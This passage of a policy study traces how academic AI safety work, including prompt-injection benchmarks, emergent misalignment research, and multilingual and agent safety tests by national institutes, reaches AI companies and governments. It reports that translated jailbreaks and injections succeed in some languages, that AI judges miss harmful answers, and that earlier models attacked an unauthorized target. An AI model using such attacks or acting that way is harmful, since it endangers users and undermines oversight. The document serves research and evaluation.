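The group could fine-tune GPT-4o because OpenAI sells that service through its API, but only OpenAI could look inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI credit the outside group with the discovery, reproduce it in other settings and examine the model's activations. They found an internal pattern that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal answers.

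Outsiders with limited access had found a problem, and OpenAI then worked out part of the cause, so this is a clear case of a company using outside research. OpenAI suggested that developers might watch for the pattern during training as an early warning, but this doesn't show that OpenAI changed how it trains its own models.

### Where the tests in system cards come from

This section includes these cases because somebody used them, so they are a biased sample. A fairer check is to take the tests named in a developer's system card and trace where they came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good choice because it is long and recent.

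The count below covers published tests from outside OpenAI with results in the card's sections on robustness, alignment, monitoring, biology and cybersecurity. Each test counts towards the country of its lead author or organisation, and SecureBio's several tests count as one. The count excludes private datasets and tests that OpenAI is retiring.

| Country | Number | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | Gray Swan's prompt-injection arena; SHADE-Arena (hidden sabotage); CoT-Control (control over written reasoning); GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions); WMDP (dangerous knowledge); SecureBio's virology tests; ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) |
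| Canada | 1 | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) |
| Not assigned | 4 | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench (all cybersecurity) |

OpenAI's reference list has no entries for the four cybersecurity benchmarks. Even if all four came from countries without a frontier developer, those countries would account for five of the thirteen tests. Britain, counted separately, has no benchmark in the table, but the UK institute and Apollo Research in London both tested Astra themselves.

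The one Canadian test, MMLU-Pro, comes mainly from the University of Waterloo. OpenAI uses it only as a source of questions for CoT-Control and credits it to a 2020 paper on MMLU, the older American test that MMLU-Pro extends. Searching the card's references for the Waterloo paper would therefore not reveal that OpenAI used the test.

The card's robustness section does not mention AgentDojo. For prompt injection, OpenAI relies on its own automated attacker and on Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports a Gray Swan benchmark in its Claude Mythos 5 card, and again cites an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection in its Mythos 5.1 card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, but this count does not include it.

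Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, so university work did reach these cards, but it came through a company and from an American university.

 

Companies probably choose Gray Swan for its service as much as for the quality of its tests. A company about to release a model wants fresh attacks and people who can run them on its schedule. The Gray Swan benchmark that OpenAI used has 1,810 attacks from competitions held in 2026, and a professor on one-year grants would struggle to offer anything similar.

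An academic benchmark, ExploitGym, led OpenAI to change its practice. The change is well documented, but an accident prompted it rather than a research finding. OpenAI writes that difficult problems from ExploitGym were "at the heart of" the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models behaved in seriously misaligned ways. OpenAI then put strict controls on training and testing, and turned some of the benchmark's hardest problems into a new test by planting a tempting target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

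### Ageing, leaks and measuring the wrong thing

Public benchmarks quickly become less useful. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* article on Humanity's Last Exam, gives the example of MMLU, on which language models now score above 90%. AgentDojo's standard attack also became less effective, working on GPT-4o in 48% of cases in June 2024 but on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 7% by February 2025.

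This is a good objection to a fixed list of attacks, but a weaker one to the simulated settings in which the attacks take place. CAISI got its 81% by running new attacks in the old settings, which researchers were still using in 2026. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairings of user tasks and attacker goals. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines whether a security comparison of 13 models from six providers, covering all four settings, holds up when the test conditions change, and its title suggests that the comparison may not.

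Leaks are harder to deal with, since any developer can download AgentDojo's tasks and code and train on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI suspects that something similar inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a version with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

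The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret, but anyone testing a closed model has to send them to the company that runs it.

 

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private prompts from the model because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. A university that keeps its test private also loses most of its potential users. AgentDojo is public, so CAISI and Meta could adopt it without asking anyone.

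Even a new, secret benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. CAISI tested five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files, and found an average success rate of 57%. That average hid large differences between the goals, and a harmless email matters far less than stolen files. When CAISI's staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. AgentDojo counts a single attempt, but a real attacker can often try again. Debenedetti and colleagues list further limits of their benchmark, including fairly simple attacks and no images.

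Tests written inside companies have similar faults. OpenAI found that a variable name in one of its private biology tests revealed that each question had exactly one right answer, and some versions of the model detected this. On its own test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios when the attacker had 15 attempts.

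Public tests have the advantage that their users can repair them. CAISI fixed AgentDojo's bugs, and OpenAI found a weakness in how SEC-bench Pro assigns credit and reported its improvement to the maintainer. This suggests that a university's published score deserves considerable suspicion after a year, though the software that produced it can stay useful for much longer.

### Company co-authors and credit

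The universities' share of the authorship varies a great deal across these works:

| Work | Authors | At universities outside the United States, China and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 2 | 2 (Tübingen) |
| RobustBench | 8 | 5 (Tübingen and EPFL) |
| AgentDojo | 6 | 6 (ETH Zurich, three also at Invariant Labs) |
| AgentHarm | 14 | 1 (EPFL) |
| CaMeL | 10 | 2 (ETH Zurich, one also at Google) |
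| Emergent misalignment | 8 | 2 (Warsaw and Toronto) |

Full credit gives Poland and Canada one paper each for the work on emergent misalignment, while fractional counting gives them an eighth of a paper each. Neither rule is a good measure of who did the work. AgentHarm has fourteen authors, but Andriushchenko is listed first, which in this field usually means that he did a large part of it.

A company is more likely to use research when its employees are co-authors, because they know what its products need and whom to tell. But that use is weaker evidence of the university's influence, since the company might have done the same work alone. Nearly everyone who wrote CaMeL worked at Google, which could probably have built some version of it without ETH. Google tested CaMeL on ETH's benchmark, however, and would otherwise have needed another way to measure the result.

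Use by organisations that had no hand in the research therefore deserves more weight. AgentDojo does best by this standard, because CAISI, Meta and xAI all used it without having helped to write it. xAI's use of AgentHarm also counts, but AgentHarm's inclusion in the British library does not. OpenAI's follow-up to the emergent misalignment finding counts too, although most of the credit for the finding belongs to the non-profit in Berkeley. CaMeL has the best claim to have changed a product, but this use is the least independent because the company that owns the product employed most of CaMeL's authors.

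## Where the researchers go

Universities also train researchers, and a company that never runs a university's tests may still hire its graduates. A doctoral student spends years learning how to attack a model, or how to tell whether a defence works, and takes those skills to the next job. Citation counts and system cards don't show this contribution, so the evidence has to come from employment surveys, migration data and individual careers.

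### Employment and migration data

On 3 December 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory published a post on AI talent hubs that used PATHWISE, its tool for tracking jobs and graduates in new technologies. The group says users can look up which institutions in a state such as California produce the most graduates in a field. PATHWISE covers only regions of the United States, so users can't follow anyone from Zurich or Toronto.

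The best survey of new AI doctorates, the Computing Research Association's yearly Taulbee Survey, combines Canada with the United States. Stanford HAI, drawing on that survey, reports that 62.75% of the 2024 graduates went into industry, 31.59% into academia and 1.96% into government. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2020 figure for industry, nearly 70%, as a sign of academic decline.

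Among graduates who entered one of those three sectors, industry's share rose to 77% in 2022 and then dropped to 65% in 2024. Companies hired about the same number in both years (280 and 288), while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Many of the academic jobs are presumably temporary postdoctoral posts, so some of these graduates may later move to companies.

All of this concerns AI in general. "Industry" includes banks and carmakers as well as Anthropic, and the number of safety researchers who joined a frontier developer could be very small.

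There seem to be no equivalent public data for Switzerland, Germany, India or Singapore. Swiss universities awarded only 187 doctorates in all of computing and information technology in 2023, compared with 324 in Canada and 1,004 in Germany, according to Stanford HAI. Only a fraction of these graduates work on AI safety, so a country could lose most of its new experts in the field in a given year if a few people left.

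Stanford HAI also publishes migration data, which cover more countries. The data come from the company Zeki and track people who have written AI research or built AI models and datasets. Net flow is the number who moved into a country minus the number who left. The index gives it as a 12-month rolling average, presumably in people per month. The last column multiplies that figure by twelve and divides by the country's total.

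| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow per month | Net flow per year, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.6 | −0.5% |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 | −0.4% |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | −0.3% |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 | −0.1% |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | +0.3 | about zero |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 | +0.2% |
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | +0.1% |

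"Brain drain" is a strong term for losses of half a percent or less. The American gain has also fallen by more than 90% from its peak of about 325 a month in 2022. But net flow measures only the number of people, so a country that loses its leading researcher on prompt injection and gains a newly qualified engineer has a net flow of zero.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the think tank Interface, covers a much larger and more loosely defined group, 1.6 million technical AI workers identified from public professional profiles. It found that the share of AI workers in Germany who had taken their first degree there rose from 46% to 49.8% between April 2024 and September 2025. In Switzerland, the share rose from 32.7% to 35.8%. Interface suggests that these countries are keeping more of their graduates. They may be, but the share would also rise if fewer workers came from abroad, because it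 measures who works in a country rather than where its graduates went.

Switzerland may train people for other countries, but nearly two-thirds of its own AI workers took their first degree abroad, so other countries paid for much of their education. Singapore also depends on foreign training, though the share of its AI workers with a Chinese first degree fell from 15.3% to 10.8% over the same period. In the United States, the share with an Indian degree rose from 15.6% to 19%.

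Interface found that, for the first time in years, more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. Germany's small loss in the Zeki data is consistent with this, because those data cover researchers and inventors and count moves to and from every country.

Canada has better data on whether graduates stay, though the data cover science and engineering as a whole. According to the news site Decoder, a Statistics Canada study of people who graduated between 2015 and 2020 found that 88.9% of domestic graduates and 63.6% of international ones were still filing Canadian taxes three years later. The rate was lowest among people with doctorates and graduates of top-ranked universities. Hemmadi (2025), in *Canada isn't losing as many STEM grads as you think*, likewise reported that most graduates stay but the brightest young technologists may still be leaving. Someone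 who finishes a doctorate in AI safety at Toronto is in both of the groups most likely to leave, so the national average probably overstates how many of these researchers stay. A graduate who takes a job at an American company's Toronto office would also count as having stayed.

### Four careers

Roger Grosse is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to his university page. At Anthropic, he works on training data attribution, which means finding out which training examples led a model to behave as it did.

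The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but this is infeasible for a large model with billions of examples. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. In the standard formula, the influence of a training example on *f*, a measure of some output, is −∇*f* · H⁻¹ · ∇L. Here ∇L is the direction in parameter space in which the model's error on that example rises fastest, ∇*f* is the direction in which *f* rises fastest, and H describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the parameters change. If *f* measures how likely the output is, a large positive result means that giving the example more weight in training would have made the output more likely.

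Grosse took his work on influence functions with him to Anthropic. CIFAR's page *Roger Grosse* lists a 2022 paper on the method that he wrote with Juhan Bae and others, and the Vector Institute lists a later one that applies it to large language models. The method requires a model's parameters and training data. Outside professors don't have these for Claude, so they would need a position at Anthropic to apply the method to it.

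Roger Grosse also continues to train people in Canada. He supervises work on influence functions in a Toronto-based stream of MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. Participants can use influence functions to study emergent misalignment, among other things, according to the MATS page *Roger Grosse*.

Cem Anil, one of the students who went to a frontier developer, completed his doctorate at Toronto under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton and is now a research scientist on the same Anthropic team as Grosse. He also co-authored the influence-function paper on language models. He mainly studies robustness and how language models generalise, and a university could have kept that research agenda if he had become a professor.

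David Duvenaud left his university for Anthropic and later returned. According to his CV, he worked at the company from June 2023 to October 2024 and led a team of five that built evaluations to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future* credits him and Grosse with "pivotal roles" in a framework for testing whether a model could sabotage the people using or overseeing it. The institute is part of their university and both men hold chairs at the institute, so "pivotal" may overstate their roles. Anthropic wanted the tests to meet its own policy, which is good evidence that it used them but not that a result changed a release.

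Duvenaud first became known for methods such as neural ordinary differential equations, which have no particular connection to safety. He seems to have joined Anthropic with general skills and come home with a safety agenda. Since his return he has lectured in Toronto on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and he belongs to a federal advisory group on AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals*. He now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once AI can do most of what people do (MATS's *David Duvenaud* calls this "civilizational alignment"). A company probably wouldn't assign that topic to an evaluations team.

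Edoardo Debenedetti is a less clear example. By the time of the CaMeL paper, he was affiliated with both Google and ETH Zurich. He took a test, AgentDojo, with him.

These careers are easy to find because they went well, and three of them link the same department to the same company. They are examples of what can happen when researchers move, and can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Loss or transfer?

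One view is that the home country pays for a researcher's training and then loses an independent expert. Klyman and colleagues argue that a well-funded academia could be "a more neutral arbiter" in policy debates than companies, which have products to defend. They also worry that if students can learn how powerful systems work only by joining a company, universities will gradually lose the ability to teach the subject.

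They attribute the departures partly to computing power, although few academics in the Georgetown survey named it as a reason to leave. Pay seems a more likely cause. Klyman and colleagues put the average American computer science professor's salary at $113,000, compared with total compensation of $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company like Meta.

The opposing view is that university ideas reach company practice most effectively when companies hire the researchers. An engineer could easily overlook a paper on evaluations among thousands of others, whereas Duvenaud could decide what his team built. Toronto lost 16 months of a professor's time, and the Canadian government got an adviser who had worked inside a frontier developer.

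The fact that someone moved is consistent with both readings. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens afterwards, both at the university and in the researcher's new job. If Toronto produces as many new safety researchers in the five years after a departure as in the five years before, the loss is small. If the post stays empty or goes to someone in another field, the loss is large, even if the person who left does excellent work.

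Companies hire researchers whose work they already want, so comparing the methods of people who moved with those of people who stayed would be misleading. If a method first appears in a company's safety tests after its inventor is hired, and there is no sign that the company was interested in it earlier, that is much better evidence that the inventor brought it there.

Independence is harder to measure. One could count how many of a country's safety professors have no current ties to a frontier developer, and check whether people who return publish findings that embarrass their former employer. Even people who stay are not always independent. Duvenaud advised Cohere for more than two years before he joined Anthropic. Grosse's dual post keeps him teaching in Toronto, but a government would find it awkward to ask him for an outside opinion on Claude.

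AgentDojo is evidence against the strong form of the transfer argument, since it shows that a public test can spread without the people who wrote it changing jobs. Moving people probably matters most for work like Grosse's, which needs data that companies won't release. For that kind of research, a sabbatical or a dual post provides most of the benefit without the university losing the researcher permanently. A permanent move like Anil's is a loss to the university unless somebody replaces him.

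### Paying people to stay or return

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs give professors long-term federal money for research and training students. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* reported six new chairs and one renewal in November 2026. One went to AJung Moon, who develops ways to check the safety of a whole robot before anyone deploys it. Another went to David Meger, who works on robots that learn to operate outdoors, so the programme funds AI research in general.

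Grosse and Duvenaud both hold these chairs, and CIFAR has funded Grosse's since 2017, with a renewal in 2023. The chairs didn't stop either man from working for Anthropic, but both are still professors in Toronto. That is encouraging, though their tenure-track careers, students and other chairs there also gave them reasons to stay. To show that the programme helps keep researchers in Canada, CIFAR would have to compare the share of chairholders who are still there after five or ten years with the share of unsuccessful candidates of similar standing who are.

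European governments have their own schemes. Interface lists the EU's Choose Europe for Science, tax breaks for foreign specialists, and Dutch and German recruitment websites, and it attributes the new movement from the United States partly to policy. The timing makes it hard to credit any single measure with much of that movement. Several of the European programmes began only in 2025, and the US government announced its $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas in September 2025, the month the data end. France also had recruitment measures, but its long-term talent visas fell by 7.9% in 2025, and the category that includes scientists grew by only 1.4%.

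India has put more effort into training researchers than into bringing them back. Its national AI programme, launched in 2024, is meant to support 500 doctoral candidates and thousands of younger students. Because more researchers leave the country than move there, some of these students will probably end up working on safety in California.

Canada's newest programme is far larger than its AI safety grants. In August 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced C$504 million over eight years for 64 research chairs, and over C$37 million to recruit 63 "emerging leaders" within a year. The winners come from 13 countries and include dozens of Canadians who chose to stay. These figures cover only recruitment, and it will take years to see who remains.

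The average chair is worth about C$7.9 million, more than three times what CIFAR awarded to all 12 of its AI safety projects in 2025. A safety researcher who won a chair would have the mid-sized support that Canada's safety funding lacks. But the fields the government highlighted were Arctic governance, molecular imaging and transport.

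## What national safety institutes and universities test together

Researchers who stay in Canada, Singapore or Australia can also work with a national AI safety institute, which lets university research reach government without going through a company. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, a group of these institutes ran three joint tests of AI models. Staff graded the models' answers in languages including Cantonese and Swahili. Knowledge of local languages is probably the best thing a small country can offer that a company in San Francisco may lack.

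### Eight institutes compared

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published records of all three tests to estimate how many people each institute contributed. The table gives their estimates for the July 2025 test of AI agents, as a rough guide to the size of each testing team. The results in the last column come from the two longest test reports, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

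| Institute | Host | Universities' role | People | One published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | The university hosts the institute | 12 | Two AI agents passed 46% and 23% of safety tasks on average |
| Canada | Federal government | Professors direct the research programme and win its grants | 9 | 21 answers were acceptable in English but not in Farsi |
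| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Academic centres work through a central hub | None | None in the joint tests |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | The National Institute of Informatics supplied test questions | 3 | Prompt injection beat one model 64% of the time in Japanese, 26% in English |
| South Korea | ETRI, a government research institute | Government researchers do most of the work | 7 | 98 injections worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
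| Australia | Industry department | Government scientists do most of the work | 14 | Agents solved many hacking tasks on some attempts but not others (joint result) |
| France | Several public bodies, together called INESIA | Includes Inria, which shares many teams with universities | 6 | Models resisted over 90% of one kind of injection in French and 20% of another |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission staff do most of the work | 4 | Doubling an agent's text allowance barely improved its hacking (joint result) |

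Singapore's national safety institute has the closest link with a university. In 2024 the government chose an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University to serve as the institute. The university also produces much of the country's top-cited safety research.

In Canada, professors are more involved with grants than with testing. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal direct the research programme, as Lowey reported. CIFAR also set up a council to guide the programme, drawing on the National Research Council and the AI institutes in Montreal, Edmonton and Toronto. Academics therefore have a good deal of influence over what the programme studies, but the national safety institute has no regulatory power.

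Australia relied on its national science agency, CSIRO, for the multilingual test. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers at Data61, CSIRO's data and computing arm, with contributing technical expertise.

Every body in the table except India's was a member of the international network of institutes in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, the British and Canadian governments recommitted their institutes to working together, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

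### The network and its change of name

Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Kenya, the United Kingdom, the United States and the seven in the table. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

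The new name drops the word "safety", a change that AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* attributes to a new focus on the science of evaluation. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote more bluntly that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first guide to good practice. It advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance and keeping proper logs. The French institute added a paper for evaluators with little money. It recommends that they first ask what decision the work will inform, and which results would change the next step. That is a good question to ask about the network's own tests, which look like this:

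| | Pilot | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan | Singapore |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Material | School maths, reading and exam questions | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
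| Grading | Fixed answers | An AI judge and native speakers | Two AI judges and native speakers |
| Main result | English well ahead of Yoruba and Swahili | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English | Low pass rates, with no steady language pattern |

Britain led separate cybersecurity tests alongside the multilingual and agent ones. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues looked for a later joint test and found none, so the network seems to have moved from testing models to writing guidance.

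The pilot was mainly practice for joint testing. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, its organisers wanted to find out how three governments could run the same test, and they knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. Experts met weekly and recorded their decisions. The language gap they found was in general ability, so it is weak evidence about whether safeguards work.

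### The multilingual test

The prompts came from three collections. Meta's CyberSecEval supplied 251 prompt injections. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied 400 questions about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. The other 48, on private and sensitive information, came from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, which works closely with the country's universities.

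Institutes translated the English prompts into nine languages by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts on both models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the third model's where the two differed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues labelled the models A and B without revealing which was which. Most languages had slightly lower rates than English, but all stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, though, the English rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

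The most worrying gap was in resistance to prompt injection, and it doesn't show up in the averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the injections acceptably. Both models were 8 to 10 percentage points worse at resisting injections in French than in English, but their overall scores in the two languages differed by only around one point because they handled private information better in French.

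In Canada's Farsi work, only 21 of the 496 answers compared (about 4%) were bad, but some had faults that a native speaker could catch and an English-speaking tester would probably miss. Asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model advised users in English to avoid contact and report it, but in Farsi it suggested talking to the neighbour. Another Farsi answer refused to reveal defence secrets, then recommended passing on such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram.

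Translating a prompt isn't enough to make it a good test. One Cantonese prompt was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian grader was judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. One of the models also answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

Weak language skills can make a model look safer. One French prompt told a model to avoid discussing space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so it passed the test by not mentioning space travel.

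### Native speakers against the AI judge

The AI judge's mistakes are a stronger reason to use native-speaking graders than the language gap is. Companies and researchers use AI judges because they can grade thousands of answers cheaply. The judge's grades differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

Japan published enough detail to show how much this matters. Its graders checked 400 Japanese answers from each model to the MLCommons questions:

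| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers found by people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Failure rate according to people | 20% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the AI judge | 10% | 2.75% |

The judge never marked a good answer as bad, but it missed about half of the first model's bad answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. A company that relied on it would have thought its model was at least twice as safe in Japanese as it actually was.

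The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In Farsi, it missed refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer, although Farsi speakers often explain themselves before saying no. It also accepted a story about a man called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

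The human verdicts have problems too. Only one person graded all the Farsi answers. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Graders could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which the Japanese team wanted to change. Seeing it probably made graders more likely to agree with the judge, so the real rate of disagreement with the judge may be higher.

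The size of the language gap is less certain, because most results come from a single run and one of the two models officially supported only English. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better in these languages.

### Other evidence on less-resourced languages

Two studies that Adan and colleagues cite found much larger gaps. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University in the United States translated harmful English requests into other languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. The requests succeeded less than 1% of the time in English and 53% of the time in Zulu. Deng and colleagues, from Nanyang and the Chinese company Alibaba, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in less-resourced languages as in well-resourced ones.

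The Zulu figure shows that a model trained to refuse a request in English can still answer it in another language. The figure is from an early version of GPT-4 and is not a guide to current models.

In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence also ran a less formal test, a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Working in English and their own languages, they looked for cultural stereotypes in models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and the national programme AI Singapore. Testers who know which stereotypes are common in Vietnam or Malaysia can write prompts that a translated American benchmark would not contain. However, the testers chose their own attacks, so the exercise produced examples rather than failure rates. Unlike the joint test, it can't measure the gap between English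 and other languages.

### The agent test

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts through tools, such as email and payments. Singapore's part of the July 2025 test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a prompt injection, or were so vague that an agent could mistakenly send private data to the wrong person.

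The French institute contributed 13 tasks from ETH Zurich's AgentDojo, and another 25 came from ToolEmu, a benchmark led by researchers at the University of Toronto. Together they made up about a quarter of the 156 tasks. This is a documented case of a group of governments using academic work, and two of them had already used AgentDojo on their own.

Pass rates ranged from 33% to 57% across languages for the larger, closed model and from 14% to 35% for the smaller one. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools, so the failure rates overstate how often agents did harm. Unnecessary refusals and problems with tools were common even in English. English had a small overall lead, due to the larger model alone.

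AI judges did worse here than with chatbots. One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, a judge classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The errors were generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. They are a small but useful part of the test, since most of the other tasks came from English-language benchmarks.

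The cybersecurity strand had little to do with language. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran it (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles while varying settings such as the agent's tools. On about half of the puzzles in the easier of the two benchmarks, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A tester who tries each puzzle only once could therefore easily get a misleading score.

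### Who controls the tests

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test is different from being able to run one. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring method.

The point is a good one, but the evidence has limits, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Reports tend to describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, and Canada may have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues also define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so institutes without machines unsurprisingly score badly on it.

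Anyone could download both models in the multilingual test, so permission was not an obstacle. Japan and Australia ran some of the prompts themselves. To do the same, an institute needs GPUs and engineers, which a university with a national supercomputer might be able to lend. The renewed British–Canadian partnership may also help, since the two governments plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

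Britain did as much with an institute inside government as Singapore did with one inside a university. Singapore's example alone can't show that being inside a university makes an institute more capable.

### Did anything change?

Neither of the two long reports records a developer changing a model or a test in response. Vij and colleagues advised developers, among other things, to train and test models on material written in each language as well as on English benchmarks. But they didn't name the model behind each result, which made it easy for Mistral and Google to ignore the results. Naming the models would have done no harm, since both were already public.

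The institutes did change their own methods for the agent test, using two AI judges instead of one and keeping the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet, as the Japanese team had recommended. They also translated the instructions given to the models and judges to see whether that affected the results. These changes meet the standard for a changed decision because government bodies made them in response to evidence and documented them, but they concern how to test AI, not what anyone may release.

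Testing before release seems to have more direct effects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). They also note that the institute's main weakness is that it can't compel a company to share a model.

That arrangement proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. In September the White House wanted an American review before the British institute tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By October the US government had dropped its request that companies withhold unreleased models from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Smaller institutes can hardly count on getting access if the British institute, which has some of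 the best in the world, can lose it at another government's request.

Apart from the EU AI Office, most other institutes have no stronger legal backing. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies.

Smaller institutes also risk repeating work that the United States and Britain already do well. This is a reasonable concern for English-language cybersecurity tests, for which Britain has more specialists. Some repetition is useful because it shows whether a result depends on who ran the test, but governments don't each need their own version of the same hacking benchmark.

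The complaint is much weaker for languages. A British team without Farsi speakers would have missed the advice about the armed neighbour, and the AI judge did miss some of the unsafe details in Farsi. Companies can also hire native speakers, and some surely do, but an institute has the advantage of being able to publish its findings and train people who stay in the country.

The network hasn't made full use of this advantage. Hindi and Telugu were among the languages in which AI judges made the most mistakes. Most speakers of both languages live in India, but no Indian institute took part in the tests. India's academic centres would be an obvious place to find graders for both languages.

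## Who writes the documents that govern AI

Researchers can also influence governments by writing the reports and rules that officials work from. A government that appoints a professor to write one relies on the professor's judgement, but not necessarily on their papers. Authorship is therefore good evidence that a country's experts have a say, but weaker evidence that their published work changed a rule.

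### Counting the authors

The *International AI Safety Report* names an institution for nearly everyone who worked on it. Yoshua Bengio chairs it from Montreal. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, works at Inria in France, and Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the three chapter leads, works at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. The report lists 33 writers besides Bengio, and 24 senior advisers who comment on drafts.

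The table sorts them by the country of their institution, using the head office for non-profits. It also sorts the 13 experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the eight members of the committee behind the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities.

| Group | United States | China | Britain | Elsewhere | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
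| International report, writers | 11 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| International report, senior advisers | 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
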